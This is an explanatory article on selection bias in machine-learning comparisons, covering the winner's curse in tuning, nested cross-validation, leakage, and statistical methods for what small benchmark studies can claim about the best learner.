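Some configurations really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the formula for this case. Let t be the standard deviation of the configurations' true accuracies, and e the standard deviation of the part of the error that differs between configurations. The winner then scores √(t² + e²) × m(K) above the average of all the configurations, and a fraction t²/(t² + e²) of this lead is genuine. If t and e are both 1 point, the best of 50 configurations scores 3.2 points above the average, but only 1.6 points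 of that lead is genuine.

### The same curse among learners

The top learner in a ranking is also selected for having the highest of several noisy scores, so its score tends to be too high. Suppose ten learners are equally good and the gap between any two learners' scores has a standard deviation of 5 points across datasets. The winner's mean score will be too high by about 1.7 points on average with ten datasets, and by about 0.8 points with 50.

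*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect for rankings of language models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models shared first place with a score of 79.2%. The paper estimates that this score is 0.9 points too high. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

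### Wrong scores, wrong configurations and wrong rankings

Tuning can inflate a score, lead the researcher to choose the wrong configuration, or reorder a ranking, and each can happen without the others. Suppose the configuration with the best score gets 92% but has a true accuracy of 90%, while a lower-scoring configuration has a true accuracy of 91%. The published score is 2 points too high, and users lose 1 point of accuracy because the researcher chose the wrong configuration.

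Decision theorists call that lost point regret. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a paper on choosing among treatments in experiments, connect the quantities:

inflation of the chosen option's score = (its score − true value of the best option) + regret

In the example, this is 2 = 1 + 1. A fresh test set would show that the chosen configuration is about 90% accurate, but it wouldn't recover the percentage point that users lose.

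*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 10% of cases, the configuration that looked best during tuning was worse than the default or the first one tried. The effect was usually mild but occasionally severe.

Inflated scores can change the ranking only if the inflation differs between learners. If tuning inflates every learner's score by one point, the order is still correct even though every score is too high.

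### Cawley and Talbot's experiments

The standard account of how selection bias affects tuning is in Cawley and Talbot (2010), *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They began with artificial data, for which they could estimate a classifier's true error as precisely as they liked. They drew 1,000 training sets of 64 rows each and, on every set, adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the cross-validation error. On average, the true error also fell for the first 30 to 40 steps. After that it rose while the cross-validation error kept falling, because the adjustments were now fitting chance patterns in the 64 rows.

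They then compared two versions of the same learner on 13 benchmark datasets. The simple version has one hyperparameter that controls how similar two rows must be to influence each other, while the flexible version has a separate one for every column. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one by setting all these hyperparameters to the same value, so it would never be worse if tuning were perfect. But the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible version on only one. On a heart disease dataset, the flexible version had the better tuning score but a test error of 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

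In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot produced a false winner by tuning one of three similar classifiers differently from the others. When they tuned all three afresh on every training set, the average ranks were almost equal, at 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. Many researchers at the time instead tuned a classifier on only the first five of 100 training sets and used the median of each hyperparameter for all 100. When Cawley and Talbot used this shortcut for just one classifier, its average rank became 1.23, against 2.38 for each of the others, and its advantage over both was significant in a Wilcoxon test.

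The comparison was still unfair when all three classifiers used the shortcut. The same classifier led, with an average rank of 1.54 against 2.23 for each of the other two, though the difference wasn't significant. On 5 of the 13 datasets, it gained significantly more from the shortcut than the one rival it was compared with. In a further test, the shortcut helped most when the tuning was least reliable, and so hid a real weakness.

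A recent experiment seems to contradict this. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 neural networks on five image and language tasks, with eight kinds of network per task. They picked the best configuration of each kind using either validation rows or the test rows. Picking on the test rows inflated the scores of all 40 combinations of network and task, but the rankings barely changed when every network had this advantage.

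The two results are compatible. Fregonara and colleagues gave every network the same number of random configurations, and networks on the same task had nearly the same hyperparameters, so luck could raise their scores by similar amounts. The classifiers in the older study used different tuning procedures, some noisier than others. The same flaw leaves a ranking intact only if it helps all the learners about equally, which readers usually can't check from the published scores.

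### Nested cross-validation

Cawley and Talbot recommend treating tuning as a part of training and repeating it from the start for every test set. Nested cross-validation does this when there are too few rows for a large separate test set:

1. Divide the rows into five parts and set one aside.
2. Compare all the configurations by cross-validation on the other four parts, and choose the best.
3. Train the chosen configuration on those four parts and score it once on the part set aside.
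4. Repeat this for each of the other parts, then average the five scores.

The inner comparison in step 2 still produces inflated scores, but the researcher uses them only to choose a configuration. The published score comes from rows that did not influence that choice. Different rounds may choose different configurations, so the score describes the learner together with its tuning procedure, not any single configuration. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) cites Varma and Simon's 2006 finding that the procedure gives "an almost unbiased estimate of the true error".

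Tuning once on all the rows and then cross-validating the chosen configuration can make its error look smaller than it is, because every test row has already influenced the choice. Cawley and Talbot found that this happened on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 points, even though the learner had only two hyperparameters.

With 50 configurations and five parts in both the inner and the outer division, nested cross-validation requires 1,255 training runs, compared with 250 for ordinary cross-validation. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, tested 12 learners on 115 datasets to see whether the extra computing is worthwhile for someone who only wants to choose a learner for one dataset. They found that ordinary cross-validation generally led to an equally good choice for practical purposes, as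 long as the learners had few hyperparameters. The scores from ordinary cross-validation are still too high, so a researcher who wants to publish scores needs the nested version.

### Unequal tuning

A learner can also gain an unfair lead when all the test scores are unbiased. Suppose two learners are equally good, and the true accuracies of each learner's configurations have a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher tries 100 configurations of the new learner and 10 of the old one, and always identifies the best. The new learner's best configuration will be about 2.5 points above average, and the old learner's about 1.5. The new learner's 1-point lead will hold up on a fresh test set, because its chosen configuration really is better. If the researcher had tried the same number of configurations for each, neither learner would have an advantage.

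*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text about methods that learn by trial and error, warns that if one method gets a large tuning budget and another is run with its default settings, the comparison measures tuning effort as much as quality. It recommends giving each method "a comparable opportunity to perform well", which doesn't require using the same hyperparameters for all of them.

It isn't obvious how to give learners comparable opportunities for tuning. A fast learner can try more configurations than a slow one in the same time, but if both try the same number, the slow learner gets more computing time. In their biomedical benchmark, Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues limited the tuning time and also capped the number of configurations at 100 for most models and 25 for one. They note that equal time limits don't produce equally exhaustive searches, since models also differ in how often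 training fails and in how many configurations they have.

A tuning budget large enough to find good configurations may be too small to rank the methods. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares methods for controlling simulated systems, with up to 200 configurations per method and dataset. On tasks with continuous controls, such as how hard to push, most of the improvement in scores came within the first 25 to 50 configurations, but the ranking took longer to approach the full-budget ranking. On tasks with a few discrete actions, the ranking came close to the full-budget ranking within 10 to 25 configurations, while scores kept improving.

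### A victory on 513 datasets

AutoML programs choose a learner and its configuration automatically. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) investigated why their own program, Orcetra, had done so well against two established ones, FLAML and AutoGluon. Orcetra is a fairly simple random search. Each program had a nominal 60 seconds per dataset. On 513 datasets, Orcetra had the best score on 57.1%, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, with ties on the rest. Orcetra beat FLAML on 393 datasets and lost on 91 (sign test, p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶).

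The result passed the usual checks. Some datasets were versions of one another, but Orcetra's win rate was 57.4% on the 378 left after keeping only one per name. Orcetra also did better in an earlier comparison with a 30-second budget.

But the comparison had two serious faults. Orcetra scored every candidate on the test rows and reported the best score, while the other systems chose their models on training rows and used the test rows once. Orcetra also checked the time only before starting a new candidate, so a slow candidate could run far past the deadline. It took a median of 120 seconds per dataset, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon, and 1,351 seconds in one case.

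The researchers made the second fault worse by processing four datasets at a time on one machine, so the programs competed for its processors. As a result, FLAML and AutoGluon tried fewer candidates, while Orcetra took longer.

For a corrected run, Zhang and Zhao had Orcetra make its choices using validation rows, enforced its deadline from outside the program and gave all the programs equal shares of the machine. On a random sample of 143 of the datasets, Orcetra's win rate fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, while FLAML won on 28.0% and AutoGluon on 27.3%. Orcetra beat FLAML on 73 datasets and lost on 62, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.39). Against AutoGluon, it won on 68 and lost on 62 (p = 0.66).

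The researchers scored the same new searches in two ways on 104 datasets to measure the effect of choosing on the test rows. Orcetra won on 37.5% of the datasets when it chose on the test rows and on 32.7% when it chose on validation rows, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. The researchers attribute most of the remaining drop to unequal amounts of computation.

These estimates of how much each cause contributed are rough. The 4.8 points amount to five datasets out of 104, and the share attributed to computing is whatever remains after subtracting them. The corrected searches tried a median of 16 candidates, compared with an estimated 40 in the original run, so choosing on the test rows had less opportunity to help. In the earlier 30-second comparison, Orcetra and FLAML had used almost the same median time, yet Orcetra won on 78.4% of the datasets. Test-row selection may therefore have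 contributed more than 4.8 points to the original results.

### Predicted and measured inflation

Before the corrected run, Zhang and Zhao calculated that choosing a candidate by its accuracy on the test rows could inflate that accuracy by at most about 1.30 points. They used a common approximation that replaces m(K) with √(2 ln K), which is 2.72 for 40 candidates. The measured inflation averaged 0.27 points, about a fifth of the bound.

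The measurement was lower than the prediction, which the researchers attribute mainly to the candidates sharing their test rows. The approximation is also too high for small K, as Hu and Tang point out, and there were fewer candidates than expected. Correcting for both, with m(K) at 1.77 for 16 candidates, reduces the prediction from 1.30 to 0.85 points. A correlation of about 0.9 between the candidates' errors would explain the rest of the gap. The bound also compares the best score with that of the average candidate, while the measurement compares it with that of the candidate picked on the validation rows, which is usually a good one.

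On two-thirds of the 79 classification datasets in this measurement, the inflation was exactly zero, because the same candidate scored best on both the validation rows and the test rows. On one dataset it was 3.25 points. Even a small average inflation can determine the winner on many datasets, since Orcetra's median lead over the better of its two rivals in the original comparison was only 0.10 points.

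### Why more datasets don't help

Picking the configuration that happened to score best on each dataset inflates a learner's average score, and adding datasets reduces the noise in that average but not the bias. Suppose two learners are equally good, but tuning inflates the score of one by half a point on every dataset, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of 5 points across datasets. The inflated learner then has an apparent gap-to-noise ratio of 0.1. By the formula for ordering two learners, the probability that it wrongly ranks first rises from 62% with 10 datasets to 99% with 513.

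A tiny p-value makes it very unlikely that Orcetra won because of a lucky choice of datasets, but it doesn't rule out a fault present in all of them. The corrected comparison on 143 datasets was therefore more informative than the original on 513. Researchers with few datasets can't remove the noise in their rankings, but they can avoid this kind of bias.

### Leakage on 2,047 datasets

Choosing a configuration on the test rows is a form of leakage, which occurs when information from the test rows influences training or tuning. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared several forms on up to 2,047 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. For each form, Roth ran a correct procedure and a faulty one on the same data and recorded the difference in ROC-AUC, which runs from 0 to 1:

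| Fault | Average increase in ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the columns using all rows, including test rows | 0.000 |
| Using the test rows to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Choosing the best of 10 configurations on the test rows | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of 10 random seeds | 0.045 |

The first fault, which textbooks often warn about, made no measurable difference here. Both of the last two faults raised the score on 92% of the datasets.

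The figure for configurations is much larger than the 0.27 accuracy points in the AutoML study, partly because Roth compares the chosen configuration with one picked at random, so the 0.040 includes the legitimate benefit of tuning. To separate this benefit from luck, Roth assumes that no seed is truly better than another. Any gain from picking seeds is then luck, and Roth uses it to estimate how much luck to expect from picking configurations. By this estimate, luck accounts for about 88% of the gain from picking configurations on datasets cut to 2,000 rows, but only 10% with 10,000 rows.

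These percentages are uncertain because the results for seeds are hard to reconcile. In another of Roth's experiments, choosing the best of 10 seeds raised the score of random forests by only 0.016 and did not raise that of logistic regression. The gain from seeds also fell from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000. If the gain came from noise that shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it would have fallen only to about 0.037. Part of the drop may be because the larger sizes include fewer datasets. The finding that selection does far more harm than rescaling is much more certain than the split between luck and real improvement.

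### Language models that improve themselves

Some systems built on language models improve by repeated selection. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a model writes four new versions of its own instructions, scores them on a set of questions and keeps the best if it beats the current version. It repeats this for up to 20 rounds, usually with the same questions.

With only 16 questions for selection, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, an existing program for improving instructions. With 16 questions for selection, its scores showed a gain of 18.8 points on sorting bank customers' queries, but the real gain was 1.2 points. On school mathematics problems, its scores showed a gain of 6.2 points, but the instructions were really 0.9 points worse.

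Selection can also make an improvement look too small. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, studied what happens when developers pick the best of several models on a set of questions, train it further and then test whether the update helped. The original model's score was 1.3 to 3.3 points too high because the model was chosen for its high score on those questions. Only part of this inflation carried over to the updated model's score, so a comparison on the same questions understated the gain by 1.1 to 1.8 points on average.

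Reusing the questions is therefore cautious in this situation, and it saves work because the developers already have the original model's answers. With 256 new evaluations, they can compare the two models on 256 old questions but only 128 fresh ones. Chen and Li prove that a suitable test on the reused questions approves a useless update at most 5% of the time, provided that the questions are independent and the update's design was fixed before anyone saw the selection scores. In their two main experiments, reuse led to about the same final accuracy as fresh questions.

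The bias favors whichever side won a selection. In a loop, the winner is the new version, so its gain looks too large. The update study has the opposite bias because the old model was the one selected. A researcher who picks the strongest of many baselines on some datasets, then runs a new learner there once without tuning it on the test rows, likewise puts the new learner at a disadvantage.

### What the remedies cost

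Each remedy addresses only some of these problems:

| Remedy | What it corrects | Main cost when data are few |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh test rows or nested cross-validation | Inflated scores | Fewer rows for training and tuning, or many more training runs |
| Equal tuning budgets | Rankings that reflect tuning effort | Computing time, and fewer configurations if the slowest learner sets the limit |
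| Reporting performance against budget | Conclusions that depend on one arbitrary budget | More records to keep, and noisy curves |
| Shrinking the best score | Inflated scores, on average | Unreliable estimates of how much to shrink |

Testing the chosen configuration on rows that weren't used to choose it removes the bias from tuning but adds noise. If a researcher sets aside 100 of a dataset's 300 rows for this test, a score of 90% has a standard error of 3 points. Using those 100 rows to choose the best of 50 equally good configurations would instead inflate the score by about 3 points, if the configurations' errors had a correlation of 0.8. On a single dataset, the researcher may therefore see little benefit in testing on fresh rows. Across 20 datasets, however, the noise in the average falls to 0.7 points while the inflation stays at about 3 points, so fresh rows are better for averages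 over datasets.

Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions from their loops on 64 questions not used for selection. This took about a tenth as many evaluations as the loop itself, removed the bias in the reported gain, and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still as large as many of the gains. Splitting an already small set is riskier. When they used half of 16 questions to choose instructions and the other half to confirm the choice, the final instructions were 1.6 points less accurate on average than when they used all 16 to choose, although that difference could be chance.

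Reporting performance against tuning budget can take little extra computing. A researcher who has tried 200 random configurations of each learner can draw random subsets of 10, 50 or 100 from the saved results, pick the configuration with the best validation score in each subset, and average the test scores of those picks for each subset size. The curve shows whether a learner leads at every budget or only after a long search. This method needs a test score for every configuration, which the researcher must not use to choose among them. Recording these scores in Zhang and Zhao's corrected run usually required one extra prediction per candidate.

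Shrinkage pulls the best score towards the average of all the configurations, keeping only the genuine share of its lead, t²/(t² + e²). In the earlier example, a lead of 3.2 points becomes 1.6. This needs no extra rows, but the researcher has to estimate t and e, and small samples give poor estimates. In the loops with 16 questions, shrinkage removed most of the average overstatement but left errors between −8.5 and +5.8 points in individual settings. If all the scores shrink by the same factor towards the same average, the same configuration still wins.

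Xu and colleagues correct the winner's score on a leaderboard without assuming a bell curve. They repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of the tasks, rank the models on it and measure how much higher the top model scores on the sample than on all the tasks. They scale down the average difference to account for the larger number of tasks in the full set, then subtract it from the leaderboard winner's score. To check the method, they ranked models on half the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points, averaged over the benchmarks.

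No correction is best in every situation. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, when the options were nearly equal, choosing on one part of the data, scoring on another and then swapping the parts gave the least biased estimate. When the options differed greatly, the uncorrected score was best, since luck rarely decided the winner. The best way to choose an option was to take the one with the highest score on all the data. A researcher with few rows can therefore use all the training rows to choose a configuration by cross-validation, and deal with the inflation when estimating how good it is.

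## What can a small study report instead of a full ranking?

A researcher with few datasets can make a claim that is weaker than a full ranking but supported by the data, such as a short list of possible winners or a finding that two learners perform nearly equally well. A full ranking gives every learner its own place, even when the data can't separate two of them.

The hypothetical study below has ten datasets and four learners. Lite is a faster version of Boosting. The table shows Boosting's lead over each of the others in accuracy points, so a negative number means Boosting did worse.

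| Dataset (invented) | Lead over Lite | Lead over Forest | Lead over Linear | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | +0.6 | +4 | +6 | Boosting |
| Rentals | −0.4 | −3 | +3 | Forest |
| Traffic | +0.5 | +5 | +9 | Boosting |
| Soil | −0.3 | −2 | +4 | Forest |
| Retail | −0.2 | +6 | +7 | Lite |
| Energy | +0.9 | −4 | +2 | Forest |
| Insurance | +0.4 | +3 | +8 | Boosting |
| Music | −0.5 | +1 | +5 | Lite |
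| Patents | +0.2 | +1 | +4 | Boosting |
| Tickets | +0.3 | +5 | +7 | Boosting |
| Mean | +0.15 | +1.6 | +5.5 | |
| Standard deviation | 0.47 | 3.60 | 2.27 | |

By mean accuracy, the order is Boosting, Lite, Forest, Linear.

### A set that contains the likeliest winner

Painsky (2025), in *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm*, replaces the single winner with a set of learners. The set should be as small as possible but still contain, with 95% confidence, the learner most likely to win on a new dataset. The researcher counts each learner's wins, divides by the number of datasets n, and keeps every learner whose share of wins is within D of the leader's share p:

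D = 2z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. The likeliest winner can trail the leader because chance raised the leader's share, lowered the likeliest winner's share, or did both. Each of these errors exceeds z × √(p(1 − p)/n) about 2.5% of the time, so the gap between the two shares exceeds D at most about 5% of the time.

Suppose the leader won 40% of the datasets. With 20 datasets, D is 2 × 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/20), or 0.43. That is more than the leader's whole share, so the set includes every learner, even those that never won. D falls below 0.40 only with 24 or more datasets. With 176 datasets, D is 0.14 and a learner needs at least 45 wins to be included, so the set can contain at most three learners.

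The formula is only valid for large samples. It treats the win shares as following a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when most learners have only a few wins, and it uses the observed share in place of the true one. It also assumes that no two learners tie for most likely winner. Painsky therefore offers another version for samples of any size. It uses a bound T such that, with 95% confidence, every learner's observed share is within T of its true share. The leader's observed share is then at most T too high and the most likely winner's is at most T too low, so 2T is a safe margin.

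Better mathematics can't make the margin much smaller. Painsky proves that, in large samples, any valid margin must be at least about two-fifths of D if the top two learners are almost tied and neither wins on more than a third of all datasets.

Painsky applied the any-size version to three published comparisons:

| Comparison | Leading shares of wins | Learners in the 95% set |
|---|---|---|
| 36 classifiers | Random forest 26%, AdaBoost 14%, nearest neighbours 8% | Random forest and AdaBoost |
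| 20 regression methods | AutoGluon 35%, support vector machine 9%, ResNet 8% | AutoGluon |
| TabZilla's hardest datasets | CatBoost 27%, XGBoost 27%, LightGBM 23% | All of them |

In the first comparison, the Nemenyi test couldn't separate 28 of the 36 classifiers from the best one, so a set of two is much more informative. The sizes of the studies are uncertain because the shares fit 117, 111 and 30 datasets, while the paper gives 121, 57 and 36.

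The method's main weakness is that it uses only first places, although Painsky showed elsewhere that second and third places help predict winners. In the invented study, Boosting won on half the datasets, so D is 0.62 and the set contains all four learners, including Linear, which came last every time.

A set based on the scores can do better. *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) reviews methods for finding a set that contains the learner with the best average, a goal statisticians have pursued since the 1950s. A simple version drops a learner if any rival is significantly better in a one-sided test, with a threshold of 0.05 divided by the number of rivals. By the union bound, the chance of dropping the truly best learner is then at most 5%.

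With four learners, the p-value threshold is 0.017. Boosting beat Linear on all ten datasets, which has a one-sided p-value of 1/1,024, so Linear drops out and the other three stay. In a study of ten learners, eight datasets are enough to drop a learner that loses to the same other learner on all eight.

### Checking only whether the leader leads

Some readers only want to know whether the learner with the most wins is really the one most likely to win. Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, prove that an ordinary two-sided test between the winner and the runner-up can answer this. The researcher can ignore the other learners, however many there are.

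A test of the winner against the runner-up needs no correction for the other methods. The runner-up is the hardest to rule out, so any evidence strong enough to rule it out also rules out the rest. The test does need to account for choosing the winner after seeing the data, because the winner's lead over the runner-up can't be negative. Accounting for this doubles the one-sided p-value, which a two-sided test already does.

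Hung and Fithian illustrate the method with a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans in 2016, in which Donald Trump had 276 supporters and Ted Cruz 214. If the two were equally popular, their 490 supporters would split like coin tosses, and a split this uneven has a p-value of 0.006. They then compared second place with third, and so on down the list until a comparison failed. The first four places passed. This procedure keeps the chance of verifying any wrong place to at most 5%.

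One survey asked 20 schoolchildren which of seven values mattered most to them. Eight chose fame and five chose benevolence. The researchers tested whether fame's share exceeded one in seven and reported a p-value of 0.006, but comparing fame with benevolence gives a p-value of 0.58.

In the invented study, Boosting's five wins against Forest's three give a p-value of 0.73, so the lead is not significant. Neither is a lead of 8 wins to 5 on 20 datasets. For 8 wins to be significant, no other learner could win more than one dataset, so the other 12 datasets would need 12 different winners. If the top two learners' true chances of winning a dataset are 40% and 25%, a study needs about 220 datasets for an 80% chance of confirming that the leader is ahead.

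The procedure gives no information about methods ranked below the first failed comparison. In the comparison of 36 classifiers, random forest's lead over AdaBoost just missed significance, so the procedure stopped there. Painsky's set, by contrast, excluded nearest neighbours and every method ranked below it.

*Gaussian Rank Verification* (2025) extends the test to normally distributed scores with unequal noise, where a noisy learner in third place can be harder to rule out as the best than the runner-up. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that the original test can exceed its stated error rate across only the studies that a particular candidate wins, and gives a correction.

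### A zone of practical equivalence

In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli and colleagues propose replacing the p-value with the probabilities that the first learner is practically better, that the two are practically equal, and that the second is practically better. They count two classifiers as practically equal if they differ by at most one percentage point. The Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each possible gap between the learners is before the study, and updates it with the scores. The researcher then adds up the updated probabilities of the gaps that fall under each of the three outcomes.

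The main example compares naive Bayes with AODE, a refinement of it, on 54 datasets. The probability that AODE is practically better is 89.7%, that the two are practically equal is 10.3%, and that naive Bayes is practically better is almost zero. The Wilcoxon test's p-value of about one in a million is evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter.

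A p-value doesn't measure how likely two methods are to be practically equal, as two other pairs show. AODE and hidden naive Bayes don't differ significantly (p = 0.65), and the Bayesian analysis gives a 95.6% probability that they are practically equal. Two versions of a decision-tree program do differ significantly (p < 0.001), yet the probability that they are practically equal is almost 100%.

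The 89.7% depends on how the analysis uses the size of the gaps. The program draws 150,000 sets of random weights for the datasets, each representing a possible population. For each population, it records which zone the average gap on two randomly chosen datasets falls into most often. AODE's zone was the most common in 89.7% of the populations.

The results on individual datasets look less decisive. The two classifiers were within a point of each other on 27 of the 54, AODE was ahead by more than a point on 24, and naive Bayes was ahead by that much on three. But AODE sometimes led by much more, up to 17 points, which puts many of the two-dataset averages in its zone. A simpler version of the test that only counts the datasets in each zone would give practical equality a probability of about 69%. A third model, which Benavoli and colleagues prefer because it also uses the noise within each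 dataset, gives AODE 72% and equality 28%. Readers therefore need to know which model produced a probability.

Researchers can set the threshold for a verdict based on how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict. If it is 20 times as bad, they should give a verdict only when it is more than 95% likely to be correct.

The answer depends on the prior and the width of the zone, both of which the researcher chooses. The prior counts as half a dataset with a gap of zero. It hardly matters with 54 datasets, where it has about 1% of the total weight and moving the imaginary gap to either extreme changes AODE's 89.7% only to 88.8% or 90.4%. With ten datasets, the same prior has about 5% of the weight.

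A stronger prior can reverse the conclusion of a small study. In the invented study, an analyst who considers all mean gaps equally plausible beforehand gets a 69% probability that Boosting is practically better than Forest and a 28% probability that they are practically equal. A sceptic who expects most true gaps to be within about a point, and so uses a bell-curve prior with a standard deviation of one point, gets 34% and 64%. With 54 datasets and the same observed mean and standard deviation, the first analyst would get an 89% probability that Boosting is practically better and the sceptic would get 75%, so both would consider that the most likely result.

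The width of the zone of practical equality matters just as much here. If the first analyst widens it from one point to two, the probability of practical equality rises from 28% to 63%. The width would still matter with 54 datasets, because the observed gap of 1.6 points is between one and two points. But readers would know that the true gap is probably between 0.6 and 2.6 points and could apply their own limit. With ten datasets, the researcher has to choose the width before seeing the scores, because otherwise that choice can determine the conclusion.

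### Resampling whole datasets

The bootstrap can put an interval around almost any result, such as a mean gap, an average rank or an Elo rating. A researcher with ten datasets draws ten times from them at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the result. The researcher repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated values.

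To support claims about new datasets, a researcher must resample whole datasets. *TILE* (2026), a paper on a method for tables with text, ranks 36 methods on 100 datasets by Elo, using 303,345 pairwise matches. Matches on the same dataset tend to go the same way, so resampling single matches would make the ratings look too certain. The paper also calculates the gap between two methods within each resample, because their separate intervals don't show how uncertain the gap is. TILE's lead over its comparison method had an interval of 284 to 408 Elo points and was positive in all 200 resamples.

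These bootstrap intervals are unreliable with very few datasets. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains that for a mean they are too narrow by a factor of √((n − 1)/n) on average, or about 5% with ten datasets and 11% with five. The spread of a small sample also varies a lot by chance, which the usual t-interval allows for but the ordinary bootstrap doesn't. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a "95%" bootstrap interval for the mean gap contains the true value only about 90% of the time with ten datasets and 85% with five.

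Taking more resamples doesn't help with this, because they all come from the same few datasets. It only reduces the random error from the resampling itself, and the same paper recommends at least 10,000 resamples for that. Erickson and colleagues used 100 for TabArena's Elo intervals, so each end of a 95% interval depends on the two or three most extreme resamples on that side.

The problem is worst for shares close to 0% or 100%. Linear won none of the ten datasets, so it wins none in any resample, and its interval is 0% to 0%. Yet a learner that would win a quarter of all datasets has a 6% chance of winning none of ten. In simulations, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the basic bootstrap's 95% intervals often had coverage below 95% for shares of 80% or more with fewer than 50 observations. Its preferred method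 adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling.

Bootstrap intervals for ranks can be unreliable when learners are tied. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) simulated learners on single datasets and used the bootstrap to compute an interval for each learner's rank. The intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties, but only 66% of the time with them. Their own method instead compares every pair of learners with a corrected test. If three rivals are significantly better than a learner and five are significantly worse, the interval for its rank runs from fourth from the top to sixth from the bottom.

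Neuhof and Benjamini then combine these intervals to predict a learner's rank on a new dataset, cutting off the most extreme values at both ends. With N datasets, the error rate of this step is at least 2/(N + 1), or 18% for ten datasets, unless the interval covers every possible rank. Allowing another 5% for errors within the datasets lowers the best possible guarantee to 77%. With the same allowance, a 90% guarantee needs at least 39 datasets.

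### Which claims ten datasets can support

The invented study supports some claims and not others:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Are the ten datasets enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting works on Mortgages | Enough fresh test rows from Mortgages | Yes |
| Linear is not the best on average | One rival with a clear lead over it | Yes |
| Boosting and Lite are practically equal | An interval for the mean gap that lies entirely inside the zone | Yes |
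| Boosting is the best on average | A clear lead over every rival | No |
| The full order is correct | A clear gap between every pair of neighbours | No |

A small study can report that a learner works on a named dataset, however few datasets it tested. Suppose Boosting is right on 91% of 2,000 fresh test rows from the Mortgages dataset, where always giving the most common answer would be right 80% of the time. The 95% interval for Boosting's accuracy is roughly 90% to 92%, so it clearly works on loans of this kind.

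Repeated cross-validation provides less evidence than the same number of independent scores would, because the training sets overlap. For ten rounds of tenfold cross-validation, Benavoli and colleagues multiply the variance of the gap by 1/100 + 1/9 instead of 1/100. The 100 scores then provide about as much evidence as eight independent ones.

**A researcher can drop a weak learner.** A weak learner usually trails some rival by a lot, so a few datasets are enough to show the difference. All three rivals beat Linear on every dataset, each with a two-sided p-value of 0.002, well below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083 for six pairs. On TabArena, Neuhof and Benjamini found that every version of nearest neighbours was consistently among the worst of 44 models, and they expect the same on new datasets. A learner dropped for its poor average, such as Linear, might still be the best choice for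 an unusual dataset or for someone who needs a model they can explain.

**Two learners are practically equal.** The 95% interval for Boosting's mean lead over Lite runs from −0.2 to 0.5 points, entirely within the zone of one point either way that counts as practically equal. Ten datasets are enough because the two learners are so similar that the gap between them hardly varies. For Boosting and Forest, the interval runs from −1.0 to 4.2 points, so the study can't show that they are practically equal or that they differ. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) set no zone in advance, and so states that none of its intervals is evidence that two conditions are alike.

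A small study may not be able to show which learner is best on average. Here, Boosting clearly leads Linear but not Lite or Forest. If the observed ratio of 0.44 between Boosting and Forest is right, a study needs about 40 datasets for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Separating Boosting from Lite would take about 78, and few users would care about the result. The researcher can still report that the best learner is probably Boosting, Lite or Forest.

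The study supports placing Linear last, but not a full ranking of the four learners. Of the three pairs of neighbours in the ranking, only Forest and Linear are clearly different. Four learners can finish in 24 orders, and the study rules out the 18 in which Linear isn't last. A pairwise comparison matrix can show this without forcing the other three learners into an order.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that papers should match their wording to such differences in evidence. If a method only has a higher mean, "ranks first on this benchmark" is more accurate than "state of the art". Oh checks whether the mean gap exceeds 0.2 standard deviations, whether the leader wins on more than 60% of the datasets, and whether it still leads after the fifth of the datasets most favourable to it is removed. On ten public leaderboards, between 39% and 75% of the pairs of top models failed at least one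 of these checks.

But a claim can pass all three thresholds and still be unsafe. Boosting leads Forest by 0.44 standard deviations, wins on seven of ten datasets, and loses its lead only when three datasets are removed, yet the p-value is 0.19. Oh's thresholds are the same for ten datasets as for a thousand, so they can't replace an interval. The fixed thresholds may also explain why Oh found similar failure rates with 7 subjects of a language-model test as with all 57, and concluded that adding tasks doesn't fix fragility. Adding tasks does make the estimate of the gap more precise, even if it doesn't make the gap larger or more consistent.

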